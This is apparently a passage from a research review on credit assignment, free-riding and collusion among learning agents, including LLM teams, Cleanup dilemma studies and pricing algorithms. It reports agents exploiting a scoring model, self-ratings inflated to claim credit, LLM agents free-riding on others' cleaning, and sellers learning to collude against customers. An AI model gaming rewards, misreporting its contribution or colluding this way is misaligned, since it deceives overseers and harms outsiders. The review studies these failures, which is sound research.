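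The shared reward raised the average score across seven mathematics tests from 50.2 to 52.0 percent, but the same model trained to work alone reached 55.1 percent. The team evidently gained little from having two agents, as one would expect if only one of them was doing the work.

Sunehag and colleagues found that sharing weights could solve the problem of an idle agent, but ReMA's agents share all their weights and the solver still became idle. The network's instructions specified which role it was playing, so it could learn to solve problems as the planner and do nothing as the solver. Unlike the soccer player that never practices shooting, this solver may not have lost any skill, because it runs on the same weights as the planner.

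### Does dividing by the number of turns cause laziness?

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of how ReMA applies GRPO. Long exchanges contain more turns, so they would otherwise have more effect on training than short ones. ReMA prevents this by dividing each turn's effect by the number of turns in the exchange:

update from turn t = Z_t / T

Here T is the number of turns and Z_t is the update a turn would produce without the division by T. If an exchange of 2 turns and one of 6 turns both succeed, each turn counts for 1/2 in the short exchange and 1/6 in the long one. Zhang and colleagues prove that a turn in the short exchange produces the larger update unless Z_t is at least three times as large in the long one. They conclude that training favors short exchanges, and therefore lazy ones, which tend to be short.

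The theorem is about the size of the update, though, not its direction. Zhang and colleagues write that a failed short exchange is penalized less than a failed long one, but their inequality implies the reverse. With equal Z_t, each turn of a failed 2-turn exchange gets three times the penalty.

These effects can cancel. Suppose short and long exchanges both succeed 60 percent of the time. GRPO scores a success +0.4 and a failure −0.6, so the average score is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, and dividing it by 2 or by 6 still gives 0. If short exchanges succeed 70 percent of the time and long ones 50 percent, and the team uses both equally often, their average scores are +0.1 and −0.1, which the division changes to +0.05 and about −0.017. In this simplified calculation, the division gives more weight to whatever the team learns from short exchanges, but it favors short exchanges only if they already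 succeed more often.

That may well be true early in training. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models do worse when they receive a task over several turns instead of all at once, because they commit to early assumptions and fail to recover. An untrained team might therefore do better when the planner simply solves the problem itself, and the division would then reinforce this habit.

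Even a real preference for short exchanges would not by itself make one agent lazy, since both agents can work hard in two turns. The evidence for a link is a correlation from the first 20 training steps, when exchanges with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than others. Teams can also use fewer turns because their agents agree sooner. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of agents that stopped talking once their results agreed. The pairs needed fewer turns as training went on, and generally solved more problems than before training.

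Zhang and colleagues report that removing the division reduces laziness but doesn't eliminate it. Their ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) support this only indirectly, because they measured accuracy instead of each agent's influence and didn't test ReMA with only the division removed. When they put the division back into their full method, its score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.3 to 47.9 percent.

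### Rewarding influence

Their full method, Dr. MAMR, drops the division and adds two terms to each turn's score:

score = outcome + 0.1 × influence + 0.1 × restart

All three terms are on comparable scales, so whether the final answer is right still matters most. For the influence term, the method calculates how much less likely the next turn becomes when the current one is hidden. A single measurement depends heavily on the exact wording, so the method groups turns that express nearly the same idea and averages their influence, an approach loosely inspired by Shapley values. (As printed, the formula subtracts the other way round, which would reward turns for having little influence. This is presumably a slip.)

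The restart term addresses a problem in longer conversations. The solver may discard its earlier replies and start again from the planner's instructions. If the final answer is right, the restart earns +1 when hiding the earlier replies makes that answer more likely and −1 when hiding them makes it less likely. If the answer is wrong, the signs reverse.

| Size of model (billions of weights) | Untrained team | Team with shared reward | One model trained alone | Dr. MAMR |
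|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| 7 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| 14 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

The figures are average percentages over the seven tests. With Dr. MAMR, the influence of both agents grew during training. The team also had a higher average than the single model at every size, though at the largest size it scored slightly lower on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

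The rewards may not explain the whole improvement. Models rarely restart without being shown how, so Zhang and colleagues first trained theirs on examples in which another model had inserted errors followed by a restart. A version without restarts still scored 50.6 percent on OlympiadBench, compared with 42.6 for ReMA and 48.6 for the single model, so the other changes seem to help too.

ReMA was also unstable. Its reward collapsed to zero after about 150 training steps with the 7-billion-parameter model and after 20 with the smallest. Laziness may have caused the collapse, as Zhang and colleagues believe, but something else in the training could have caused both.

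More detailed feedback does not always prevent such failures. When the researchers instead had a separate model score every turn of ReMA's conversations, training collapsed within 30 steps. They suspect the agents had learned to exploit the scoring model. An influence bonus could cause a similar problem, since an agent can influence its teammate by confusing it. A small bonus limits this risk, but a larger one might not be safe.

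### Could the solver have managed alone?

A more direct way to find out what an agent contributes is to remove it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, did this with a "thinker", which writes out some reasoning, and a "solver", which reads it and answers. Their method, CCPO, also has the solver answer each problem without the thinker's help. The thinker's credit is a difference reward:

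Δ = R_team − R_solo

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the thinker's reward is 1 when the team is right and the solver alone is wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 when both get the same result. A thinker that contributes nothing should therefore average a reward of 0.

Removing the solver would leave no answer, so CCPO instead rewards it with a weighted average of the team's result and the solo result. The two results count equally if the thinker has contributed nothing on average, and the team's result counts for more if the thinker has been useful.

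Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result doesn't bias the thinker's learning, and that it reduces noise if the solo result is a better baseline than zero. But GRPO already uses the group's average as its baseline, and subtracting the solo result as well can add noise.

Suppose the team gets a problem right in all four attempts, and the solver alone is right, wrong, right and wrong. With a shared reward, GRPO scores all four attempts 0 because they were equally good. With CCPO, the thinker's contributions are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so GRPO reinforces two of its messages and discourages the other two. But the solver never saw these messages when it worked alone, so the contributions differ only by chance. Averaging the four solo results before subtracting would remove this noise, but the average would cancel out when GRPO compares the attempts, and the thinker would again get roughly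 the shared reward.

CCPO could still help through the solver's reward, or because it rescales the thinker's credit before GRPO compares it. In the experiments, it did better than the shared reward more often than not. With GRPO, each of four models solved between 5 and 11 more of the 500 MATH500 problems under CCPO than under the shared reward. Results on the smaller tests were mixed. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions, one model improved from 42.5 to 52.5 percent, while another fell from 57.5 to 45.0 percent.

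Li and colleagues also trained some teams with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, including a team whose two agents were different models. Counting each combination of model and test once gives the following tally:

| Method compared with the shared reward | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO with GRPO | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| CCPO with GSPO | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| SEPO with GSPO | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Li and colleagues ran each combination only once and caution against reading much into small differences. CCPO also used more computation, because the solver had to answer every problem twice. The evidence that CCPO works better than the shared reward is therefore weak, especially with GSPO, where one model solved 13 fewer MATH500 problems with CCPO.

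To check that the solver used the thinker's messages, Li and colleagues removed the thinker after training. MATH500 scores fell from 61.0 to 56.4 percent in one team, from 53.4 to 52.0 in a second and from 77.6 to 76.0 in a third, so the thinkers contributed something, though not much in the last two teams. This is a good test for free-riding, but the paper reports it only for teams trained with CCPO, so we can't tell whether CCPO made the thinkers contribute more than the shared reward did.

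### Agents that rate each other

SEPO, the other method in the table, divides credit using the agents' own ratings. The thinker and the solver each rate themselves and their partner on a fixed scale, and SEPO combines the ratings into a share of the credit for each agent. It then compares each agent's share with that agent's average over other attempts at the same problem. The difference, multiplied by 0.2, adjusts a base reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

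If the thinker's share is 0.7 and its average is 0.5, it receives a reward of 1.04 for a right answer and −1.04 for a wrong one. The solver, with a share of 0.3, receives 0.96 or −0.96. The agent that plays a larger part in the result therefore gets more of the credit or blame.

The adjustment is small so that the ratings can't outweigh the reward for a correct answer, but this protection can fail. GSPO and many versions of GRPO divide the scores in a group by their standard deviation. If all the attempts are right, their rewards differ only because of the ratings. Rewards of 1.02 and 0.98 then become scores of +1 and −1, a gap as large as the one between a right and a wrong answer in another group.

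Agents may also learn to overrate themselves. An agent that claims more credit than usual earns more if the answer is right and less if it is wrong, so in a team that is usually right, training should push self-ratings upward until they carry little information. Honest ratings from the partner partly offset this.

### Mixing team and local rewards

Zhao and colleagues give each agent a team reward plus a local reward for its own part of the work:

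r_i = α × r_team + r_local,i

They set α to 1 without tuning it. In a programming team, one agent writes code and another writes tests for it. The team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The tester's local reward depends mainly on whether a known correct program passes the tests it wrote. The coder's local reward is 10 percent for code that compiles, 10 percent for code that runs without crashing, and 80 percent for the share of trusted tests passed, so it largely repeats the team reward. If a program compiles, runs and passes half the trusted tests, the coder receives 0.5 from the team reward and 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 from the local reward, for a total of 1.1.

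The researchers also changed which outputs GRPO compares. Four conversations about the same problem soon diverge. By the second turn, one coder may be fixing a nearly finished program and another a hopeless one, so comparing their results is a poor way to judge which made the better fix. Their method, AT-GRPO, takes four candidate outputs from the same agent at the same point in the same conversation, scores them against one another, and continues from the best. The teammate's earlier actions are the same for all four candidates, so they can't distort the comparison.

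| Task | Untrained team | Ordinary GRPO | AT-GRPO, one network | AT-GRPO, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path (finding a route on a grid) | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

With a model of 8 billion weights, ordinary GRPO lowered the team's success rates in programming and mathematics, while AT-GRPO raised them slightly above those of the untrained team. A team can therefore learn badly from a shared reward because of how the training algorithm compares attempts, even if the reward is sound.

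Some of the local rewards revealed much of the solution. In Plan-Path, 80 percent of the planner's local reward was for moving along a shortest route, which the training program had already computed. To test whether the agents depended on this help, Zhao and colleagues replaced the team reward with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the local reward with a check that the agent's output was in a valid format. The success rate fell from 96 to 93 percent in Sokoban and from 93 to 89 percent in Plan-Path, and stayed at 99.5 percent in Sudoku.

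A format check alone may be enough because it catches a failure that clearly belongs to one agent. If the planner's output is unreadable, the team fails however good the other agent's work is, and the check immediately traces the failure to the planner. Once the agents have learned the format, every candidate gets the same extra point for passing the check, and that point cancels out when GRPO compares the candidates. From then on, the agents are in effect learning from a pure team reward. This is the best evidence here that such a reward can work for language models, at least for pairs of agents on puzzles that a program can check.

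Zhao and colleagues also found clear signs of specialization. On Plan-Path, a small model's two separately trained networks succeeded in 96 percent of cases, but in only 6 percent after the researchers swapped their roles. This shows that the networks had become different, but it doesn't rule out free-riding. If one network had learned to do nothing, the team would also have failed once that network was moved into the role that does the work.

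### Removing the team reward or the local reward

Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, removed the team part instead. Their agents had roles such as planner, writer and reviewer, and worked on writing and programming tasks. The joint reward combined quality, speed, a penalty for redundant messages and conflicts, and compliance with rules. The researchers tested changes to the reward on 150 writing tasks:

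| Version | Structure and style (%) | Turns | Speed relative to one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.7 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| No comparison with the team's result without the agent's move | 96.9 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| No penalty for poor coordination | 96.1 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| Local rewards only | 94.0 | 12.1 | 2.0 |

With local rewards only, quality fell from 98.7 to 94.0 percent, about the same as the 94.2 percent scored by an untrained team built with AutoGen, a popular framework for such teams. The agents also needed more turns, which fits the idea that none of them had a reason to save a teammate's time. But dropping the joint reward probably also removed the penalty for poor coordination, and removing that penalty alone lowered quality to 96.1 percent. The missing shared goal may therefore account for only part of the fall.

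It's unclear from these results whether the team part or the local part of the reward matters more. Removing the team part lowered scores by 4.7 percentage points in the writing tasks, while reducing the local part to a format check lowered them by 0 to 4 points in the puzzles. But a point for writing style isn't comparable to a point for solved puzzles, and Zhao and colleagues simplified the team reward along with the local one. The effect of removing the team part also depends on how well the local rewards match the team's goal. A good local reward for a coder is almost the same as the team reward, so removing the team part might change little. A fair comparison would train the same team on the same task with the team reward alone, the local rewards alone, and both together.

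### How common is a plain shared reward?

Many researchers no longer give every agent the same reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) classified the literature up to May 2026. Of the 51 works with a labeled reward type, 10 use a plain shared reward, 15 use a mixture of types, such as team and individual rewards, and only 4 use purely individual rewards. Zhang selected the works by hand and warns that the counts don't represent the whole field.

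Zhang lists free-riding as a known failure of shared rewards and describes two other attempts to fix it. SHARP estimates each agent's Shapley value, and Dr. MAS (unrelated to Dr. MAMR) scores each agent's results relative to its own average instead of the whole team's. A different difficulty with mixed rewards is choosing the weights, which researchers had set by hand in every mixed reward that Zhang reviewed.

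A badly chosen mixture of rewards can even create idle agents. Some systems have an orchestrator, an agent that starts other agents and assigns them work. If its reward includes a bonus for working in parallel, it can earn the bonus by starting agents that do nothing useful. These agents are idle because the orchestrator's reward made it worthwhile to start them, not because they are free-riding to save effort. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, counters this problem with a reward for agents that finish their tasks, and reduces both this reward and the parallel-work bonus to zero over the course of training.

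Most academic experiments involve small teams. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested only pairs, and Zhao and colleagues tested mostly pairs. Many methods cover just one kind of work. MHGPO, for example, trains agents that look up documents to answer questions, and Zhao and colleagues group it with methods tied to limited forms of interaction. A remedy that works for a planner and a solver may not work in large teams, where each agent has less effect on the result and removing agents one at a time takes more computation.

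The studies also mainly measure accuracy, and sometimes speed or the number of turns. None of the four experimental studies measures behavioral diversity with a metric such as System Neural Diversity, or tests whether the agents collude. The masking and removal tests could at least show which agents contribute, but researchers rarely use them to compare rewards. When Zhao and colleagues expanded one mathematics team to seven agents, its accuracy rose from 18.2 to 47.7 percent, but they did not report how much each agent contributed.

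## What do agents learn when their interests partly conflict?

A planner and a solver with a shared reward both do better when the answer is right, but agents in a social dilemma have partly conflicting interests. Researchers often study such dilemmas in Cleanup, the game of apples and a polluted river. Willis and colleagues used this game to measure how much of their own reward agents could keep and still cooperate.

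### The river and the orchard

In the version that McKee and colleagues use, five agents move around a 25-by-18 grid containing a river and an orchard. Pollution keeps building up in the river. Apples grow more slowly as the water gets dirtier, and they stop growing above a certain level of pollution. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning. It can clean only the water just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to clean. Agents can also fire a beam that makes the target lose 50 points and the shooter lose 1.

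An agent that goes to clean the river gives up apples it could have picked, and agents that stayed in the orchard get most of the new ones that grow. McKee and colleagues found that agents with purely individual rewards began with negative scores because they kept firing at one another. They learned to stop firing but never learned to keep the river clean. The average group total ended at −9.9 points.

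### Dividing six agents into teams

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, tested a reward scheme between individual rewards and one reward shared by everybody. They divided six agents into teams of equal size and gave each agent its team's average reward, so it earned nothing from apples picked by other teams. Each agent learned from its own experience, and they ran eight trials with each team structure.

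| Structure | Usual division of labor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One team of six | 2 pickers, 4 cleaners | High reward, but less than with two or three teams |
| Two teams of three | 4 pickers, 2 cleaners | Highest reward, shared very evenly |
| Three teams of two | 4 pickers, 2 cleaners | About the same reward, shared less evenly |
| Six individuals | 5 pickers, 1 cleaner | Few apples |

The agents rewarded individually cleaned too little, and five of them relied on the work of one. The single team of six cleaned too much. In two of its eight trials, the team split into three pickers and three cleaners, which was still not the best division.

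Three teams of two also have a free-riding problem. The group needs only two cleaners, so one team can send both its members to the orchard while the other two teams supply one cleaner each. If each picker collects 600 apples, the members of the free-riding team get 600 each and everybody else gets 300. Two teams of three can avoid this by supplying one cleaner each, which gives all six agents 400.

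### Why several teams can beat one

The agents in the single team of six had no conflict of interest. If two of the four cleaners had switched to picking, everyone's reward would have risen, so the agents must have failed to learn something that was in their own interest.

Large teams give each agent less information about its own actions, but *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* also describes an advantage of having teammates. An agent can receive a reward immediately when it does something useful that earns nothing by itself. For example, a reward might be available only after an agent has pressed a switch somewhere else. A lone agent earns nothing when it presses the switch, so it has to learn that doing so leads to a reward later. In a team, a teammate may be collecting the reward at that same moment, and the agent at the switch gets a share. This happens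 more often when the agent has more teammates.

Together, these effects suggest that a team can be too small or too large. In a slightly bigger world with four places, a lone agent reached 25 percent of the best possible score and a team of two reached 67 percent. The gains shrank as teams grew larger. In Cleanup, a single team did best with two or four members, half of them cleaning and half picking. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them cleaned the same stretch of river.

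This last experiment varied the number of agents but not the size of the orchard, so crowding may explain part of the lower reward per agent in larger teams. The comparison of structures is better evidence because it kept the number of agents at six.

### How much should an agent keep?

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, replaced the choice between structures with a set of weights. An agent's "credo" consists of the weights it gives to its own reward, its team's average and the average of all agents:

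r_i = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × average of all

The weights add up to 1. With φ = 0, the reward is the same mixture of individual and team rewards as in the four-agent game. The researchers trained three teams of two agents eight times with each of 21 combinations of weights. The following table shows five of these combinations. The fourth column, calculated from the weights, shows how much an agent's reward rises when it picks one apple.

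| Own (ψ) | Team (φ) | All (ω) | Gain from picking one apple | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 | 249.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Lowest of all 21 |

The average reward was highest when agents kept a moderate share of what they picked. With full sharing, the usual result was again two pickers and four cleaners. In a typical trial, the two pickers collected over 700 apples each, so every agent received about 0.23 points per step whatever it did. A cleaner that picked an apple would have added only 0.17 points to its own reward. When each agent put a weight of 0.2 on its own reward, this gain doubled and four agents learned to pick.

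Free-riding returned when agents kept too much of their individual rewards. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, only one team properly divided the work between a cleaner and a picker. The four main pickers collected just over 400 apples each, compared with about 600 when the weight on the team was 0.8.

These results support the claim that full sharing is not always best, but they don't show that teams are essential. Four of the five best combinations put most of the weight on the team, but the fifth put none on it and did equally well. A little self-interest seems to have had the same effect as a smaller team. The apple counts come from single typical trials. Four pickers with 600 apples each would give an average of 400 per agent, well above the reported averages of 305.5 and 299.4 over all eight trials, so some trials probably went much worse.

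Radke and colleagues hypothesize that full sharing did worse because of poor credit assignment. They could have tested this by keeping the common reward and adding a difference reward. If six agents then learned to send only two to the river, poor credit assignment would have been the cause. A follow-up, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), proposes a framework in which agents tune their own weights, since the best weights are hard to know in advance.

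### Agents with different preferences

So far, all the agents in a group have had the same weights. McKee and colleagues asked what happens when some care more about others than their companions do. They borrowed a concept from psychology, social value orientation, which describes how a person prefers to divide benefits between themselves and others. They expressed it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

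An agent that has earned 10 points while the others averaged 20 is at an angle of about 63°. Each agent has a target angle, and its reward falls as the actual angle moves away from the target:

U = own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

A target of 0° is selfish, 45° means equal shares, and 90° is purely altruistic. Unlike the credo formula, the angle doesn't depend on the total reward. An agent with a target of 45° isn't penalized when everybody earns equally little, which may be why groups of such agents did so badly in Cleanup.

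The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew a new group of five for each episode. Agents in uniform populations all had the same target, while those in varied populations had targets spread around an average.

| Target angles | Total reward of the group in Cleanup | Equality (1 = equal shares) |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 |
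| Varied around 45° | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Varied around 60° | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Varied around 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

The low equality among pure altruists surprised McKee and colleagues. Agents that all want others to have the reward face a problem, because somebody has to collect it. Most of the agents specialized in public work, and a few in collecting the reward. The paper also describes a more familiar version of this problem from earlier work, in which one or more agents ignore the apples and clean for everyone. In both versions, uniform reward sharing fixes who does the public work, and those agents keep doing it whatever group they are in.

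Such rigid roles cause problems when groups change. If 24 of 30 agents only cleaned and 6 only picked, about 30 percent of randomly drawn groups of five would contain no picker, and nobody in them would eat the apples. In a varied population that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher target angles cleaned more, and agents left for the river while they could still see unpicked apples.

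McKee and colleagues conclude that varied populations learn more general policies. They base this on the median agent's return, which was 14.4 in varied populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. In a second game, where apples regrow only if agents leave some unpicked, the median returns were 27.8 and 15.8, although uniform populations of altruists collected the most in total. A high median means that most agents do fairly well in groups drawn from their own population, but McKee and colleagues didn't test the agents with unfamiliar partners.

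The comparison also lacks a uniform population with a target of 75°, the average target of the best varied populations. Those populations may have done well because 75° is a good target, not because their members differed. The two kinds of population share only one average, 45°, and their totals in Cleanup there were 6.3 and 1.1, both close to zero. Among the varied populations, a wider spread of targets had no clear effect on the median return in Cleanup.

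In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained a selfish agent against partners with varied preferences, then tested it with new partners in games other than Cleanup. Training with varied partners helped in games where the best move depends on what the partner does. It failed in a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent learned to act the same way with everyone. This is understandable, since defecting gives a higher reward in any single round whatever the partner does, but defecting works badly against partners that retaliate.

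### Language models in the same dilemmas

These worlds are much simpler than most real work, with only two jobs and a handful of agents that can't talk to each other. The best team structure also depends on details such as how many cleaners the river needs. Language models can reason about the dilemma in words, so they might behave quite differently.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in a harder version of Cleanup, where the agents had to discover which combinations of tools removed which kinds of waste. Five copies of the same model played together for five trials, each pursuing its own score. The researchers didn't train the models, which learned only by keeping notes from one trial to the next.

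To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated the effective number of cleaners:

effective cleaners = 1 / Σ s_i²

Here s_i is agent i's share of the cleaning. If two agents do 40 percent each and a third does the remaining 20 percent, the result is 2.8. The number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that was slow to master the tools.

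Fewer cleaners could mean a better division of labor, as it did for Radke's six agents, or it could mean free-riding. The total amount of cleaning helps to distinguish the two. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both their cleaning and their returns high. Teams of four other models, including GPT-6-Sol, cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." As Guo and colleagues point out, agents see only their own apples, so they may credit a good trial to their picking and overlook the cleaning that made it possible.

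The researchers also put five different models in one group. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river even after it noticed that others had stopped, and it earned far less than it did among its own copies. The models that cleaned least gained most. The mixed group still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In a harvesting game where apples regrow only if enough remain, Claude's agent stopped holding back because the others ate whatever it left. One cooperative agent can clean the river for the whole group, but it can't stop four others from overharvesting. Each game used only three randomly generated worlds, so the rankings of models are less certain than this general pattern.

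In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), a language model wrote one program for all ten agents in the game Cleanup and revised it three times to raise their average reward. In one condition the model was given only that average, and in the other it was also given measures such as how equal the rewards were and how long the apples lasted. With the extra measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs earned the group 2.75 points per step, compared with 1.79 without them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's earned 1.37, compared with 1.14. The ranges across runs overlapped between the two conditions.

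Gallego explains the improvement by noting that a low average reward can mean too few cleaners or too many. With too few, the apples run out early, and with too many, rewards are unequal because each use of the cleaning beam deducts a point in this version. Radke's single team of six, which sent four agents to the river, also learned from an average that didn't show which mistake it was making.

Neither study compared language models trained with individual rewards to those trained with team rewards. Experiments on selection come closer. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six players start with 40 units each and can pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool doesn't reach 120, they may lose everything they kept. The paper calculates which of five models would spread if players tended to copy those who earned more.

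When the population was a single table of six, selection favored Qwen3-235B, which often skipped the last payment. With a 90 percent risk of loss, groups selected this way reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection at moderate and high risk instead favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid its fair share. At a single table, a player spreads by earning more than its tablemates, even if the whole table does worse. In a larger population, players at a failed table also compete with players at successful ones.

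Group size also mattered in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). Selfish strategies took over in groups of 64 in all three games tested, but in groups of four, selection between groups partly rescued cooperation in two. More reasoning may not help, since *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. Researchers also use Cleanup to study deliberate cheating, as in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026).

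*Avalon-M1* trains a model on a team reward and tests versions of it from different stages of training in games they had not trained on. In a public goods game, players contributed 81 percent of their money at step 100 of training, 31 percent at step 150 and about half at the end. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout training.

In another game, eight players each chose between a safe payoff and a joint hunt that had a higher payoff but failed unless six took part. The share choosing the hunt fell from 98 to 56 percent over training. In their reasoning, the players increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not use selfish language more often. A team reward in training evidently doesn't guarantee that agents will trust one another in a new situation. Without a comparable model trained on individual rewards,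 we can't tell whether the team reward caused the decline.

### Teams against one another

An agent rewarded only for its own team's results has no direct reason to help other teams. The game Cleanup partly hides this problem because a team that cleans the river for its own benefit also helps its rivals.

Radke and colleagues also used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which agents can choose whom to help. They divided 30 agents into five teams of six and paired them repeatedly. Each agent could see its partner's team. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 2 points in one condition and 5 in another. Agents learned to cooperate only with teammates when the benefit was 2 points, and with everyone when it was 5.

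The second result is encouraging but may be fragile. A team loses a point when one of its members helps an outsider, and it gets no immediate return, however much the outsider benefits. In their work on credo, Radke and colleagues suggest that agents get such strong positive feedback for cooperating with teammates that they cooperate with others too. If that is right, cooperation with outsiders is a habit from training, and agents could lose it if they learned to distinguish outsiders from teammates better.

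The tests of *Avalon-M1* included a game with eight players in two teams. Players could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team or put them in a pool that benefited everyone. Early in training, they spent 56 percent of their tokens against the other team. This share fell to about 2 percent and later rose to 10–12 percent. Most of the tokens no longer spent on attacks stayed with the players or went to their own team, and the common pool never received more than 1 percent.

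## Which rewards lead agents to collude?

Both team rewards and individual rewards can lead agents to collude. Agents with a team reward are designed to pursue their joint payoff, so they will harm outsiders whenever that payoff doesn't count the harm. Agents with individual rewards start as rivals, but if they meet repeatedly, each may earn more by cooperating with the others at outsiders' expense than by competing. Researchers have studied this mostly in pricing, where the sellers' extra profit comes from their customers.

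### One market under two rewards

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the simulated market that most later work uses. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and both set their prices at the same moment in every round. The first seller then sells

q₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x_i = exp[(2 − p_i) / 0.25]

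Here p_i is seller i's price, and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. A seller that cuts its price sells more, partly by taking customers from its rival. The formula gives these profits for a single round:

| Prices | Profit of each seller | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive price) | 0.223 and 0.223 | 0.45 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly price) | 0.337 and 0.337 | 0.67 |
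| One charges 1.66, the other 1.92 | 0.412 and 0.201 | 0.61 |

Suppose both sellers charge 1.92. If each seller's reward is its own profit and they meet only once, either gains by cutting its price to 1.66. The other would then gain by cutting its price too, and neither has a reason to stop until both charge 1.47.

If both sellers receive the joint profit as a shared reward, the same price cut lowers their reward from 0.67 to 0.61. They therefore act like a single firm with two shops and charge the monopoly price, without threats or repeated interaction. Partial sharing also raises prices. With a weight w of one half on the team average, the sellers settle at a price of about 1.62, a third of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

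Adding the customers' gains to the sellers' payoff would protect the customers, because the sellers' best price would then be 1, the cost of production. A difference reward based on joint profit would improve credit assignment, but this would only help the sellers find the monopoly price sooner.

With individual rewards, whether two sellers keep prices high depends on what happens after one of them cuts its price. Suppose each seller charges 1.92 until the other undercuts it, and 1.47 forever afterward. A cut then raises a seller's profit by 0.074 once and lowers it by 0.114 in every later round. If a seller values profit in the next round at δ times profit now, the cut doesn't pay when δ is above about 0.39. More generally, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it, a result game theorists call the folk theorem.

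### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple learning agents would find such an arrangement without instructions. They used Q-learning, as Balch had for robot soccer, and rewarded each seller only with its own profit, with δ set to 0.95. A seller chose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and could see both prices from the previous round, so its table covered 225 situations and held 3,375 estimates. The sellers chose at random at first and experimented less over time. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

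The researchers measured the result as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. An average profit of 0.32 per seller, for example, gives Δ = (0.32 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.85. Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ came out between 0.7 and 0.9. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

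High prices largely disappeared when the sellers had no way or no reason to punish a price cut. Sellers that couldn't see past prices made only slightly more than the competitive profit. When sellers gave little weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), Δ fell to 0.16, and the limited choice of prices alone could account for up to 0.12 of that.

The researchers forced one seller to lower its price for a single round to see how the other would respond. When both had been charging 1.78, the other cut its own price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's profit over time by 3 to 4 percent, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts, and that this kept prices high.

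### Punishment or unfinished learning?

The sellers might instead have kept prices high because they never found a profitable way to undercut each other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that economists call collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain it, and "spurious" if the algorithms have merely failed to find profitable price cuts.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this with 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and reproduced the main findings. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, and a forced one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

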